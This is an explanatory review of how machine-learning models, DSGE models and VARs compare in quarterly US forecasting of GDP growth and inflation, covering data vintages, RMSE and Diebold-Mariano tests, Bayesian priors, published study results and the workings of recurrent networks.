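# Machine learning against DSGE and VAR models in quarterly macroeconomic forecasting

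## The question, the data and how forecasts are scored

Macroeconomic forecasts predict economy-wide quantities such as inflation, unemployment and gross domestic product (GDP, the value of all the goods and services a country produces). Central banks need them because a change in interest rates takes a year or more to have its full effect on the economy, and governments need them to plan budgets. Economists mostly forecast by quarter because GDP is a quarterly figure. They have long relied on two families of model. The equations of a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model follow from assumptions about households, firms and the central bank. A vector autoregression (VAR), which needs no such assumptions, is a set of linear regressions of each variable on recent values of all the variables.

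Over the past decade, researchers have compared machine-learning models with DSGE and VAR models. The main ones are recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one quarter to the next; gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees; and automated machine learning (AutoML), software that trains many kinds of model and keeps the best. A machine-learning model can forecast better than a DSGE or VAR model one quarter ahead and worse four quarters ahead, and the result may also depend on how much data it had to learn from.

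The main difficulty is a shortage of data. Quarterly GDP for the United States begins in 1947, so a forecaster has about 300 observations, and each decade adds only forty. That span includes about a dozen recessions, when a good forecast would be most useful. Fen and Undavia (2022), in *Improving Macroeconomic Model Validity and Forecasting Performance with Pooled Country Data*, point out two possible reasons why economists prefer simple linear models. Linear equations may suit the economy, or there may be too little data to fit more flexible ones. A larger training set should put the flexible models ahead only if the second explanation is right.

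### Growth rates, horizons and two ways to look further ahead

GDP trends upward, so forecasters usually predict its growth. US figures are normally annualised, meaning that they show what a year of growth at the quarter's pace would amount to. The Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters Documentation* (2021) gives the formula, where X is the level of GDP:

growth = 100 × [(X this quarter / X last quarter)⁴ − 1]

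A rise of 0.5% in a quarter is 2.02% at an annual rate. Annualizing also multiplies forecast errors by about four, so two studies can report very different errors for equally good forecasts. Many researchers use the change in the logarithm instead of the percentage change, and the two are nearly the same for small changes. Researchers use either one to make the series stationary, so that its average and spread do not drift over time. Economists disagree about whether to difference the logarithm of prices once or twice, and differencing once too often removes part of what a model could have predicted.

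The horizon, h, is the number of quarters ahead being forecast, so h=1 is the next quarter. A forecast of growth "four quarters ahead" can mean either growth in the fourth quarter alone or total growth over all four.

There are also two ways of getting there. Take a regression on two lags, with growth measured as a deviation from its average:

y(t+1) = b₁·y(t) + b₂·y(t−1)

To iterate, the forecaster predicts next quarter, treats that prediction as data and applies the same equation again. Suppose b₁ is 0.4 and b₂ is 0.2, and growth was 3 points above average this quarter and 1 point above it last quarter. The forecast for next quarter is 0.4×3 + 0.2×1 = 1.4 points above average, and the forecast for the quarter after that is 0.4×1.4 + 0.2×3 = 1.16. To forecast directly, the forecaster runs a separate regression for each horizon. The regression for two quarters ahead has y(t+2) on the left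 and y(t) and y(t−1) on the right.

Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2004), in *A Comparison of Direct and Iterated Multistep AR Methods*, describe the choice between iterated and direct forecasts as a trade-off between bias and estimation variance. Iterating uses the data more efficiently if the one-quarter equation is right. If the equation is wrong, for instance because growth depends on five lags and the equation has two, the mistake carries into every step, and the direct regression is more robust.

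That rule comes from linear models, and Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, show why it need not hold for nonlinear ones. Substituting the equation above into itself gives a two-quarter forecast of (b₁² + b₂)·y(t) + b₁b₂·y(t−1). Every pair of two-quarter coefficients corresponds to some choice of b₁ and b₂, so the iterated and direct versions can express the same forecasts. They can still differ in practice, because the iterating forecaster picks b₁ and b₂ to minimise one-quarter errors. If the equation also has an interaction term, b₃·y(t)·y(t−1), iterating produces terms in y(t)² and y(t)²·y(t−1), which a direct model with the original three terms lacks. Depending on the data, those extra terms can make the forecast more or less accurate. Iterating can also magnify errors in the estimated coefficients.

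A DSGE model describes how the economy moves from one quarter to the next, so forecasters iterate it to reach longer horizons. Machine-learning forecasts are often direct, meaning that each horizon has its own model. Fen and Undavia built an AutoML pipeline for each horizon, and Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *LGB+*, fitted separate models for one, two and four quarters ahead. When model families are compared, part of any gap in accuracy at longer horizons may therefore come from the forecasting strategy rather than the type of model.

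### Training, validation and test data

A model with enough parameters can reproduce its training data almost perfectly and still forecast badly, which is called overfitting. Researchers guard against it by splitting the data. They fit the parameters on a training set, use a validation set to choose settings such as the size of a network, and keep a test set for the final score. With only 300 quarters of data, setting any aside noticeably shrinks the training set. Fen and Undavia tested on the 46 quarters from the fourth quarter of 2008 to the first quarter of 2020, and used the 20 quarters before that to validate their recurrent network. They wanted a recession in both sets, and the only way to get one while keeping enough training data was to split the Great Recession between them.

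The usual design for economic models is an expanding window. The forecaster estimates the model on data up to some date, makes a forecast, adds the next quarter to the data and estimates again. Economists call this "pseudo-out-of-sample" forecasting because the researcher already knows the outcomes and only withholds them from the model. Re-estimating a neural network takes much more computing time than re-estimating a regression, so practice varies. Goulet Coulombe re-estimates every eight quarters. Fen and Undavia used expanding windows for the economic models but kept the machine-learning training data fixed to save computing time. Their network therefore had to forecast 2019 with parameters learned from data ending more than a decade earlier, which put it at a disadvantage to the economic models.

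### Databases and vintages

Most recent US studies draw on two databases that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis maintains. FRED-MD holds 128 monthly series starting in January 1959. It doesn't include GDP, so McCracken and Ng (2021) introduced a quarterly companion, FRED-QD. FRED-QD has 248 series in 14 groups, from industrial production to household balance sheets, and all but 38 go back to the first quarter of 1959. From then to the end of 2019 there are only 244 quarters, fewer than the number of series. An ordinary regression on all the series would have no unique solution, so a forecaster has to condense them, select among them or penalise large coefficients.

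The figures also change after publication. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles US GDP, issues an advance estimate about a month after the quarter ends, then a second and a third, and later revises the history again. A vintage is the data as they stood on a given date. According to McCracken and Ng, a new vintage of FRED-QD comes out at the end of every month, and the first ones after a quarter ends are incomplete. For the second quarter of 2019, the July vintage lacked 41 values, the August vintage 18 and the September vintage none. A test that ignores such delays gives a model information that nobody had at the time. Goulet Coulombe shifts 37 series that are published late forward by a quarter to account for this.

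Revisions are harder to handle. The archive on the St. Louis Fed's *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page goes back to August 1999 for the monthly database but only to May 2018 for the quarterly one, so it cannot by itself support a real-time quarterly test that covers the 2008 crisis. Many researchers settle for one recent vintage throughout, which is reasonably fair between models that all train on the same revised data but less fair to human forecasters, who had to work with the first estimates.

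### The Survey of Professional Forecasters

Comparisons with human forecasters usually use the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), which began in 1968 and which the Philadelphia Fed has run since 1990. Croushore and Stark (2019), in *Fifty Years of the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, call it the "gold standard" for comparing forecasting models. Panelists may use models, judgement or both, and researchers generally take the median forecast.

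The Philadelphia Fed sends out the survey's questionnaire just after the BEA's advance report and collects answers around the middle of the quarter. In the 2005Q3 survey, for example, panelists knew the first estimate for 2005Q2 and forecast the five quarters from 2005Q3 to 2006Q3. Some economists call the first of those forecasts one step ahead, and others call it a nowcast. By the deadline, panelists have usually also seen a jobs report for the first month of the current quarter. A model that uses only quarterly data through the previous quarter lacks that report, so the survey has an information advantage at h=1.

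Fen and Undavia scored all the forecasts, including the survey's, against 2020-vintage data, which has the opposite effect. They explain that a real-time version would have required estimating 4,600 models at each horizon instead of 100, and that old vintages for many other countries are difficult or impossible to find.

### Root mean squared error

The standard score is the root mean squared error (RMSE). The forecaster squares each miss, averages the squares and takes the square root, which returns the score to the units of the forecast. Relative RMSE is one model's RMSE divided by a benchmark's, often that of an autoregression (AR), a linear regression of the variable on its own past. A value below 1 means that the model was more accurate than the benchmark. Here is an invented year of annualised growth, with a recession in the third quarter:

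| Quarter | Actual growth | AR forecast | Squared miss | Flexible model's forecast | Squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 9.00 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| Mean | | | 2.44 | | 1.31 |
| RMSE | | | 1.56 | | 1.15 |

The relative RMSE is 1.15/1.56, or 0.73, so the flexible model's RMSE is 27% lower, even though its forecasts were worse in three of the four quarters. Without the third quarter, its relative RMSE would be 2.00. Squaring the errors gives large misses most of the weight, and in macroeconomic data large misses cluster in recessions, so the choice of test period can determine which model scores better.

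The ratio can also mislead when the autoregression in its denominator breaks down, as it did for some variables after the pandemic. Goulet Coulombe notes that any model that avoids the worst mistakes then gets a misleadingly low ratio. Some studies, including one by Marcellino and colleagues, report ratios of mean squared errors without taking the root, which would turn the 0.73 above into 0.54.

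### The Diebold-Mariano test

A model's lower RMSE may be due to luck, so researchers usually check it with a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995. They first compute the loss difference for each quarter, here the benchmark's squared forecast error minus the model's. If the two are equally accurate, these differences should average zero over the long run. The test statistic is the mean difference divided by its standard error, and a value above about 2 or below about -2 is significant at the 5% level in a large sample.

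In the invented year the loss differences are −0.75, −0.75, 6.75 and −0.75. Their mean is 1.125, with a standard error of 1.62, which gives a statistic of 0.69. Four quarters are too few to show that a 27% improvement is real. The small-sample correction described in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) lowers the statistic to 0.60 and raises the critical value to 3.18.

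At longer horizons, the standard error must account for correlation between successive forecast errors. For example, a forecast made at the end of 2007 for the last quarter of 2008 and one made a quarter later for the first quarter of 2009 can both miss because of shocks in the last three quarters of 2008, which neither forecaster could foresee. In general, two h-quarter forecasts made one quarter apart share h−1 quarters of surprises, while those made h quarters apart share none. Treating the forecast errors as independent would usually make the standard error too small, so luck could be mistaken for skill.

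Diebold and Mariano's remedy is to estimate the variance of the loss differences with their autocovariances included, which measure how each difference moves with the ones before it:

ω² = γ₀ + 2·(γ₁ + … + γ₍h−1₎)

Here γ₀ is the ordinary variance, γⱼ is the covariance between differences j quarters apart, and the standard error of the mean over T quarters is ω/√T. The sum stops at h−1 because the errors of the best possible h-quarter forecast are uncorrelated when they are h or more quarters apart. In a short test sample, the variance estimate can be negative, and then the test statistic can't be computed. In simulations of six-step forecasts by Harvey and colleagues, this happened about 20% of the time with 16 observations and over 40% of the time with eight. This is a concern for tests on data since the pandemic, such as Goulet Coulombe's later GDP sample, which has 13 quarters. Other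 variance estimators avoid the problem because they are always positive.

McCracken and Ng compared 254 model variants with an autoregression. With that many tests, about a dozen variants would be expected to pass at the 5% level by chance, even if none forecast better than the autoregression. McCracken and Ng therefore also report a model confidence set, the group of models that are statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

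### What "nonparametric" means, and what forecasts leave out

Papers in this field often call machine-learning models, such as neural networks and sets of trees, nonparametric because the data largely determine the shape of the relationship between past and future. In a VAR, the researcher assumes in advance that the relationship is a straight line and estimates only the slopes. Nonparametric models still have parameters. Fen and Undavia, who put the term in quotation marks, use a recurrent network with about 17,000, compared with three in a two-lag autoregression, counting the constant.

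Economists also build DSGE models to study policy counterfactuals, such as what would have happened to inflation if the central bank had raised interest rates a year earlier. Past correlations are an unreliable guide to these counterfactuals because people may change their behaviour when policy changes (the Lucas critique). RMSE measures only how accurately a model forecasts what actually happened, so a neural network could have a lower RMSE than a DSGE model at every horizon and still be no use for deciding when to raise rates.

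## How DSGE and VAR models forecast, and how accurate they have been

The benchmarks for machine-learning forecasts are autoregressions, VARs and DSGE models, and some of them are much easier to beat than others.

### Autoregressions and vector autoregressions

With its constant written out, the two-lag autoregression, or AR(2), is

y(t) = c + b₁·y(t−1) + b₂·y(t−2) + e(t)

where e(t) is the part of this quarter's growth that the equation misses. The forecaster picks the three coefficients that make the squared misses as small as possible. With 300 quarters of data there are 100 observations per coefficient, so overfitting is a minor worry.

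With the coefficients used earlier, 0.4 and 0.2, a forecast that starts 1.4 points above average growth falls to 0.53 points above after four quarters and 0.12 after eight. Any stationary model's forecasts return toward an average in this way. Two years ahead, accuracy therefore depends mostly on whether the model has the right average.

A VAR with p lags has the same form, but Y(t) is now a list of n variables:

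Y(t) = c + A₁·Y(t−1) + … + Aₚ·Y(t−p) + u(t)

Each A is an n-by-n table of coefficients, so last quarter's interest rate, for example, can help predict this quarter's growth. Each variable's equation has np + 1 coefficients, and the whole model has n(np + 1). A VAR with four lags of growth, inflation and the interest rate has 3 × 13 = 39 coefficients. With 20 variables, it has 20 × 81 = 1,620, and the forecaster must estimate the 81 in each equation from about 300 quarters of data.

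*Shocks and Frictions in US Business Cycles* (Smets and Wouters, 2007) shows how quickly the extra coefficients make a VAR worse. Smets and Wouters fitted VARs to seven US series from 1966 to 2004 and compared their log marginal likelihoods, which are higher for models that predict the next quarter well and lower for models with needless coefficients. The log marginal likelihood was −928 with one lag, −967 with two and −1,131 with four.

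### How a prior shrinks the coefficients

In a Bayesian VAR, or BVAR, the forecaster starts with a prior, which is a guess at each coefficient with a margin of uncertainty around it, and then combines it with the data. The most common is the Minnesota prior, named after the University of Minnesota and the Minneapolis Fed, where economists developed it (Balcilar, Gupta and colleagues, 2012, *Was the Recent Downturn in US GDP Predictable?*).

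The starting guess is that every variable follows a random walk, meaning that next quarter's value will equal this quarter's plus noise. Each variable's own first lag then has a coefficient of 1, and all the other coefficients are zero. (For series already in growth rates, some forecasters set the first one to zero as well.) In a common version, the prior standard deviation of the coefficient on lag k of variable j, in the equation for variable i, is

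v = (λ/k) × (σᵢ/σⱼ)

The ratio of the two variables' volatilities, σᵢ/σⱼ, puts the coefficient in the right units. Dividing by k makes the prior tighter for older data, and λ sets the tightness of the whole. For a single coefficient, the BVAR's estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = w × (least-squares estimate) + (1 − w) × (prior guess), with w = v²/(v² + s²)

where s is the standard error of the least-squares estimate. Suppose λ is 0.2, the two variables are equally volatile, and least squares gives a coefficient of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.15. If it belongs to another variable's first lag, v is 0.2, w is 0.64 and the estimate shrinks to 0.19. If it belongs to the fourth lag, v is 0.05, w is 0.10 and only 0.03 is left. More data would make s smaller and bring w closer to 1, so the prior matters most when data are scarce.

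With a prior of this type and some additions, Smets and Wouters' score improved as they added lags, from −941 with one lag to −907 with four. But the choice of λ matters. Edge, Kiley and Laforte (2009), in *A Comparison of Forecast Performance*, tried several values in a 12-variable BVAR. They found that loose priors gave much the same forecasts as no prior, and settled on 0.2. Even that value produced explosive forecasts with some vintages of the data, so they tightened the prior until the problem went away.

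A factor model deals with the same problem by condensing the data first. The forecaster computes a few weighted averages of all the series, usually their principal components, which capture as much of the series' common movement as possible. These factors, F₁ to Fᵣ, then go into an ordinary regression:

y(t+h) = a + β₁·F₁(t) + … + βᵣ·Fᵣ(t) + γ₁·y(t) + γ₂·y(t−1) + e(t+h)

With three factors, this equation has six coefficients, whether the factors summarise 20 series or all 248 in FRED-QD.

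### From behavioural equations to a DSGE forecast

The Smets-Wouters model has 14 equations for 14 variables, which it measures as percentage deviations from a path of steady growth. Seven kinds of random shock, such as changes in productivity or in the risk premium, push the economy off that path. The equation for consumption, c(t), comes from households that plan ahead and dislike abrupt changes in their spending. At Smets and Wouters' average parameter estimates it is roughly

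c(t) = 0.41·c(t−1) + 0.59·E[c(t+1)] − 0.12·(real interest rate + risk premium) + a term in hours worked

where E[c(t+1)] is what households expect to consume next quarter. The equation for inflation, π(t), comes from firms that can reset their prices only now and then:

π(t) = 0.19·π(t−1) + 0.80·E[π(t+1)] − 0.02·(price mark-up) + shock

Inflation rises when higher costs narrow the mark-up, which is the gap between prices and costs. A third equation describes how the central bank sets the interest rate in response to inflation and output. The other equations cover investment, capital, production, wages and hours.

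These equations cannot produce a forecast yet, because they contain expectations that nobody observes. Economists assume that people's expectations match the model's own forecasts and then solve for them. A one-equation example shows how. Let inflation be 0.8 times expected inflation plus a cost shock z(t), half of which persists into the next quarter:

π(t) = 0.8·E[π(t+1)] + z(t), with z(t) = 0.5·z(t−1) + ε(t)

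Guess that inflation is some multiple k of the cost shock. Expected inflation is then k × 0.5·z(t), and substituting it into the equation gives k = 0.4k + 1, so k is 1.67. The solution is

π(t) = 0.5·π(t−1) + 1.67·ε(t)

The equation no longer contains the expectation and looks like an autoregression. The value of k, 1.67, exceeds 1 because firms raise prices now when they expect high costs next quarter. If 90% of the shock persisted, k would be 3.57.

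Software does the same for all the equations at once and returns the model's state-space form:

s(t) = T·s(t−1) + R·ε(t)

x(t) = d + Z·s(t)

The vector s(t) holds the state of the economy, including things that no agency measures, such as the current level of each shock. The vector x(t) holds the seven published series. In the second line, GDP growth per person equals the estimated trend of 0.43% a quarter plus the change in output's deviation from its trend path. The behavioural parameters determine every number in T and R, whereas a VAR's coefficients are not restricted in this way.

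To forecast, economists first estimate the current state with the Kalman filter. Each quarter they predict the seven series, compare the predictions with the published figures and adjust their estimate of the state in proportion to the misses. The pattern of misses matters. Unexpectedly high growth together with high inflation suggests a demand shock, while high inflation with low growth suggests that firms or workers have raised their mark-ups. The forecast h quarters ahead is then

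x(t+h) = d + Z·Tʰ·s(t)

Repeatedly multiplying by T makes the current state fade at a speed that depends on the type of shock. Smets and Wouters estimated that 95% of a productivity shock persists from one quarter to the next, so about two-thirds remains after two years. They estimated 22% for a risk premium shock, so only about 5% remains after two quarters.

### Priors in place of data

The model has 36 estimated parameters, including the sizes of its seven shocks. A four-lag VAR in the same seven series has 203 coefficients. Even 36 are too many to estimate from the quarterly data alone, so Smets and Wouters gave each one a prior, as in a BVAR. Unlike a BVAR's coefficients, a DSGE model's parameters describe behaviour, so economists can take priors from outside the quarterly data.

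For example, Smets and Wouters' prior was that about half of all firms leave their prices unchanged in a given quarter, which fits what Mark Bils and Peter Klenow found in records of individual prices. The quarterly data raised the estimated share to 0.66, which means that a typical price lasts about three quarters. The prior for how strongly people's working hours respond to wages was centred on 2.0, and the estimate was 1.8 with almost as much uncertainty as before, so the data added little information. Smets and Wouters fixed five more parameters, including the rate at which capital wears out, because these seven series did not contain enough information to estimate them.

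Priors can also bring hindsight into a forecasting test. Edge and colleagues acknowledge that their priors probably reflect research done after the forecast dates, and they expect their model to do less well in real use. Smets and Wouters' prior for average inflation was 2.5% a year, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. That was a good guess for the 1990s, but a forecaster in 1990 had just seen two decades of much higher inflation.

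### The first results, against VARs

Smets and Wouters estimated their DSGE model on data from 1966 to 1989 and forecast the years 1990 to 2004, adding new data as they went. They compared it with a one-lag VAR in the same seven series. The DSGE model's RMSE for GDP was 0.94 times the VAR's one quarter ahead, 0.80 times at four quarters and 0.77 times at eight. The GDP errors grow steadily with the horizon, so they appear to be for the level of GDP rather than a single quarter's growth. A four-lag BVAR did slightly better than the VAR at one quarter and 16% worse at eight.

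For inflation, the DSGE model's RMSE relative to the VAR's fell from 0.98 at one quarter to 0.54 at four and 0.32 at eight, partly because the VAR's errors doubled over the same horizons. The DSGE model's own errors were smaller two years ahead, at about 0.17 points, than one quarter ahead, at about 0.25. A two-year forecast is mostly the model's long-run average, which the prior had pulled towards 2.5%, so the prior may have contributed as much to the accuracy as the economic theory did.

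These results encouraged central banks to take DSGE forecasts seriously. But Smets and Wouters did not include an autoregression or use real-time vintages.

### Against an autoregression, with real-time data

Edge and two fellow economists at the Federal Reserve Board tested the Board's own DSGE model, Edo, on 66 forecast dates from September 1996 to November 2004. The model has two production sectors and uses 12 data series. The dates match the Fed's eight policy meetings a year, so the 66 forecasts cover only about 33 different quarters.

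Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi (2013), in *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?*, tested the Smets-Wouters model on the years 1992 to 2007, also with real-time data. They mainly re-estimated each model on a rolling window of the latest 20 years, then repeated the exercise with an expanding window. They report errors relative to the DSGE model, but in the table below their figures are converted so that the relative RMSEs from both studies use an autoregression as the benchmark.

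| Variable and model | Study | h=1 | h=2 | h=4 | h=8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GDP growth** | | | | | |
| Edo DSGE | Edge and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| BVAR, 12 variables | Edge and colleagues | 1.10 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Smets-Wouters DSGE, rolling | Gürkaynak and colleagues | 1.06 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Smets-Wouters DSGE, expanding | Gürkaynak and colleagues | 1.18 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
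| VAR, 3 variables, rolling | Gürkaynak and colleagues | 1.16 | 1.18 | 1.27 | 1.50 |
| BVAR, 7 variables, rolling | Gürkaynak and colleagues | 1.60 | 1.42 | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| **Inflation** | | | | | |
| Edo DSGE | Edge and colleagues | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 0.93 |
| BVAR, 12 variables | Edge and colleagues | 1.09 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| Smets-Wouters DSGE, rolling | Gürkaynak and colleagues | 0.94 | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
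| Smets-Wouters DSGE, expanding | Gürkaynak and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| VAR, 3 variables, rolling | Gürkaynak and colleagues | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.31 | 1.56 |
| BVAR, 7 variables, rolling | Gürkaynak and colleagues | 2.51 | 2.42 | 2.17 | 1.77 |

For GDP growth, the autoregression was more accurate than the Smets-Wouters DSGE model one quarter ahead but less accurate at most longer horizons. The differences are small, and none is statistically significant in Gürkaynak and colleagues' main test. For Edo, only the two-quarter difference is significant.

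For inflation, Gürkaynak and colleagues found the reverse: the DSGE model was more accurate one quarter ahead, and the autoregression was more accurate from two quarters on, significantly so at several horizons. With an expanding window, however, the DSGE model was more accurate at every horizon, and its eight-quarter RMSE was a third lower than the autoregression's. They nevertheless describe the expanding-window results as qualitatively similar. Most of the change came from the autoregression, whose eight-quarter RMSE rose from about 0.27 to 0.40 points, while the DSGE model's fell from 0.31 to 0.26. This is probably because an expanding window never drops the high inflation of the 1970s, which raises the average to which an autoregression's forecasts return, whereas the DSGE model's prior holds that average down. The finding that autoregressions forecast inflation better at long horizons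 therefore applies to autoregressions estimated on recent data.

Gürkaynak and colleagues also concluded that large BVARs, then the usual benchmark for DSGE models, were a poor one. Their BVAR forecast growth and inflation less accurately than the autoregression at every horizon. They suggest that the random-walk prior may not suit these variables, but that cannot fully explain the result, because a plain random walk forecast inflation about as well as the autoregression did. The interest-rate result is more puzzling. A random walk forecasts next quarter's rate well, and a BVAR shrunk towards one should be nearly as accurate, yet this BVAR's RMSE was nearly ten times as large. In Edge and colleagues' test, a BVAR's interest-rate forecasts were almost exactly as accurate as an autoregression's at the same horizon. The problem was probably the way that Gürkaynak and colleagues, following Smets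 and Wouters' priors, set up their BVAR. They are still right to warn about the benchmark, because a DSGE or machine-learning model can look very good when compared with a badly tuned BVAR.

The rankings also changed within the test period. The autoregression's advantage in forecasting GDP growth at short horizons came from the 1990s and had disappeared by the mid-2000s. For inflation, the DSGE model's relative accuracy declined over time. Gürkaynak and colleagues point out that Smets and Wouters had designed their model to fit data up to 2004, so only the last few years tested it on data it was not designed to fit.

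### When there is little to predict

A model can have a low relative RMSE and still forecast poorly if the benchmark also forecasts poorly. Edge and Gürkaynak (2010), in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, found that the Smets-Wouters model forecast inflation and GDP growth very poorly in absolute terms, and that statistical models and human forecasters did just as badly. The DSGE model was about as accurate as a constant forecast, or slightly better.

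In Gürkaynak and colleagues' tests, when the Smets-Wouters model's forecast of next quarter's growth rose by one point, actual growth rose by only 0.36 points on average. The figure for the autoregression was 0.22. It would be 1 for a well-calibrated forecast, so users of either model would have done better to discount most of the movement in its forecasts.

Part of the explanation is that output and inflation were unusually stable from the mid-1980s to 2007, the years economists call the Great Moderation, and most of the movement that remained was noise. The theory predicts such a result, because a central bank that reacts strongly to inflation removes the deviations that a forecaster could have foreseen. But a wrong model could make the same prediction, so Edge and Gürkaynak argue that forecasts from those years are a poor way to judge models.

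Edge and colleagues compared forecasts by the Fed's staff, who use judgement and several models, with those of an AR(2) and Edo, the Fed's DSGE model, for meetings from 1996 to 2002. For GDP growth, the staff's RMSE was 10% to 30% higher than the AR(2)'s, depending on the horizon, while Edo's was 3% to 13% lower. For inflation two to four quarters ahead, the staff were much more accurate than either model, with an RMSE 16% to 30% below the AR(2)'s.

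### The New York Fed's record since 2011

All of these tests are retrospective, whereas *The New York Fed DSGE Model* (Del Negro, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) assessed forecasts that the bank's economists had made since 2011, before the outcomes were known. The bank's model is related to Smets and Wouters' but adds a financial sector. The paper compared its forecasts with the SPF median and the average of Blue Chip, a private survey. The DSGE forecasts were always older than the survey forecasts, and SPF panelists usually had one more quarter of data than the model did.

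From 2011 to 2019, the DSGE model was about as accurate as the surveys for GDP growth and slightly less accurate for inflation. After the pandemic, both the model and the surveys had larger errors. Even excluding the second and third quarters of 2020, root mean squared errors from late 2020 to mid-2023 were at least double their earlier level at all but the shortest horizons. The DSGE model became less accurate than the surveys for growth at long horizons, and the gap for inflation became much wider.

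Del Negro and colleagues explain some of the model's misses. In December 2021 the model attributed almost all of the rise in inflation to cost shocks, which had faded quickly in past data, but inflation stayed high. In June 2022, as interest rates rose, the model forecast a fall in economic activity that never happened. Its forecast of weaker growth in 2022 was more accurate than the SPF's, though.

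The model's economists revised it over time, adding temporary pandemic shocks in spring 2020 and later replacing the monetary policy equation when the Fed changed its strategy. Its forecasting record therefore partly reflects their judgement. They also use human forecasts for the near term. In the September 2024 edition of *The New York Fed DSGE Model Forecast*, Cho, Del Negro and colleagues (2024) used SPF medians for the current quarter's growth and inflation. The bank's researchers still publish these forecasts. In March 2026, they predicted stronger growth and more persistent inflation than they had in December, and named tariffs as a possible cause of the inflation (Liberty Street Economics, *The New York Fed DSGE Model Forecast*, 2026).

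Del Negro and colleagues compared the model only with surveys, so their results do not show whether an autoregression would have done better after 2020. *Macroeconomic forecasting during recessions and expansions in the US and the euro area* (Čapek, Chalmovianský and Reichel, 2026) tested 11 DSGE models and two BVARs. No model was best overall. Simple models did well in stable periods and at short horizons, while DSGE models with financial or labour-market detail did better in recessions. Adding pandemic shocks, as the New York Fed did, helped only temporarily. The BVARs were especially good at forecasting interest rates, which is more evidence that the bad results of 2013 came from one BVAR and not from the method.

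### Strong and weak benchmarks

For GDP growth one quarter ahead, an AR(2) is a strong benchmark. Edo's RMSE was only 5% lower, and the Smets-Wouters model's was higher. From two quarters to two years ahead, a good DSGE model is somewhat more accurate than an AR(2), with an RMSE up to 13% lower. A machine-learning model that improves on an AR(2) by 5% at those horizons may therefore be no better than a DSGE model. A constant forecast is also worth including as a benchmark, because every stationary model's forecast approaches a constant at long horizons.

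For inflation forecasts beyond the next quarter, the appropriate benchmark is a random walk or an autoregression estimated on recent decades. An autoregression estimated on all data since the 1960s is a weak benchmark for forecasts two years ahead, at least for the calm years before 2008.

An unrestricted VAR forecasts poorly in almost all cases, especially at long horizons. At eight quarters, even a model whose RMSE for GDP growth was 20% lower than that of Gürkaynak and colleagues' three-variable VAR would still have an RMSE 20% higher than the autoregression's.

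The two studies use "random walk" for different forecasts of GDP. Gürkaynak and colleagues applied it to the growth rate, which means forecasting that growth will stay at last quarter's pace. Its RMSE was 13% to 37% above the autoregression's at the horizons in the table. Balcilar and colleagues applied it to the level of GDP after removing the trend, which amounts to forecasting trend growth every quarter and is much more sensible.

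An AR(2) can be a strong benchmark overall but weak in recessions, because it uses only past growth and so reacts only after GDP has begun to fall. *Assessing Nowcast Accuracy of US GDP Growth in Real Time* (2019), a Bank of Latvia paper, compared an AR(2) with a Bayesian model that also used monthly data, on US growth from 1985 to 2011. Most of the evidence for the Bayesian model came from a few recession quarters, above all those of 2008 and 2009. Researchers who use an AR(2) as the benchmark therefore need to report results for expansions and recessions separately.

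## How the machine-learning models work and why they need more data

The equations of a VAR and of a solved DSGE model are linear. Recurrent networks and boosted trees can also fit curves, thresholds and interactions between variables, but they need more data to do so.

### From a linear state-space model to a GRU

Fen and Undavia (2024), in *US GDP Forecasts Without US Data*, a revision of their earlier paper, point out that economists already know the simplest recurrent network, because it is a linear state-space model. It has a state h, a list of numbers that summarises the past, and combines it with the latest data x. Leaving out the constants,

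h(t) = A·h(t−1) + B·x(t)

forecast of y(t+1) = D·h(t) + E·x(t)

The Kalman filter updates its estimate of a DSGE model's state with an equation of the same form. In the Smets-Wouters model, 36 estimated parameters determine all the weights, whereas every number in a network's A, B, D and E is a free parameter.

Software finds the weights by gradient descent. It starts with random values, forecasts every quarter in the training set and calculates how the total squared error would change with each weight. Then it moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times.

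The weakness of this simple network is that it multiplies the old state by A every quarter. If the state is a single number and A is 0.5, only 0.4% of a quarter's influence is left after eight quarters. If A is 1.1, the influence has roughly doubled by then and keeps growing. The derivatives used in training contain the same powers of A, so the software either learns almost nothing from distant events or changes the network's parameters by far too much at each step.

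A gated recurrent unit, or GRU, makes the amount of memory depend on the data. It uses the logistic function, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which turns any number into one between −1 and 1. Each quarter the software computes four things:

- the update gate, z(t) = σ(U₁·x(t) + W₁·h(t−1))
- the reset gate, r(t) = σ(U₂·x(t) + W₂·h(t−1))
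- the candidate state, c(t) = tanh(U₃·x(t) + W₃·[r(t) × h(t−1)])
- the new state, h(t) = z(t) × h(t−1) + [1 − z(t)] × c(t)

The reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate state. The new state is a weighted average of the old state and the candidate, and the update gate sets the weights. The forecast is a linear function of the new state and the latest data, as before.

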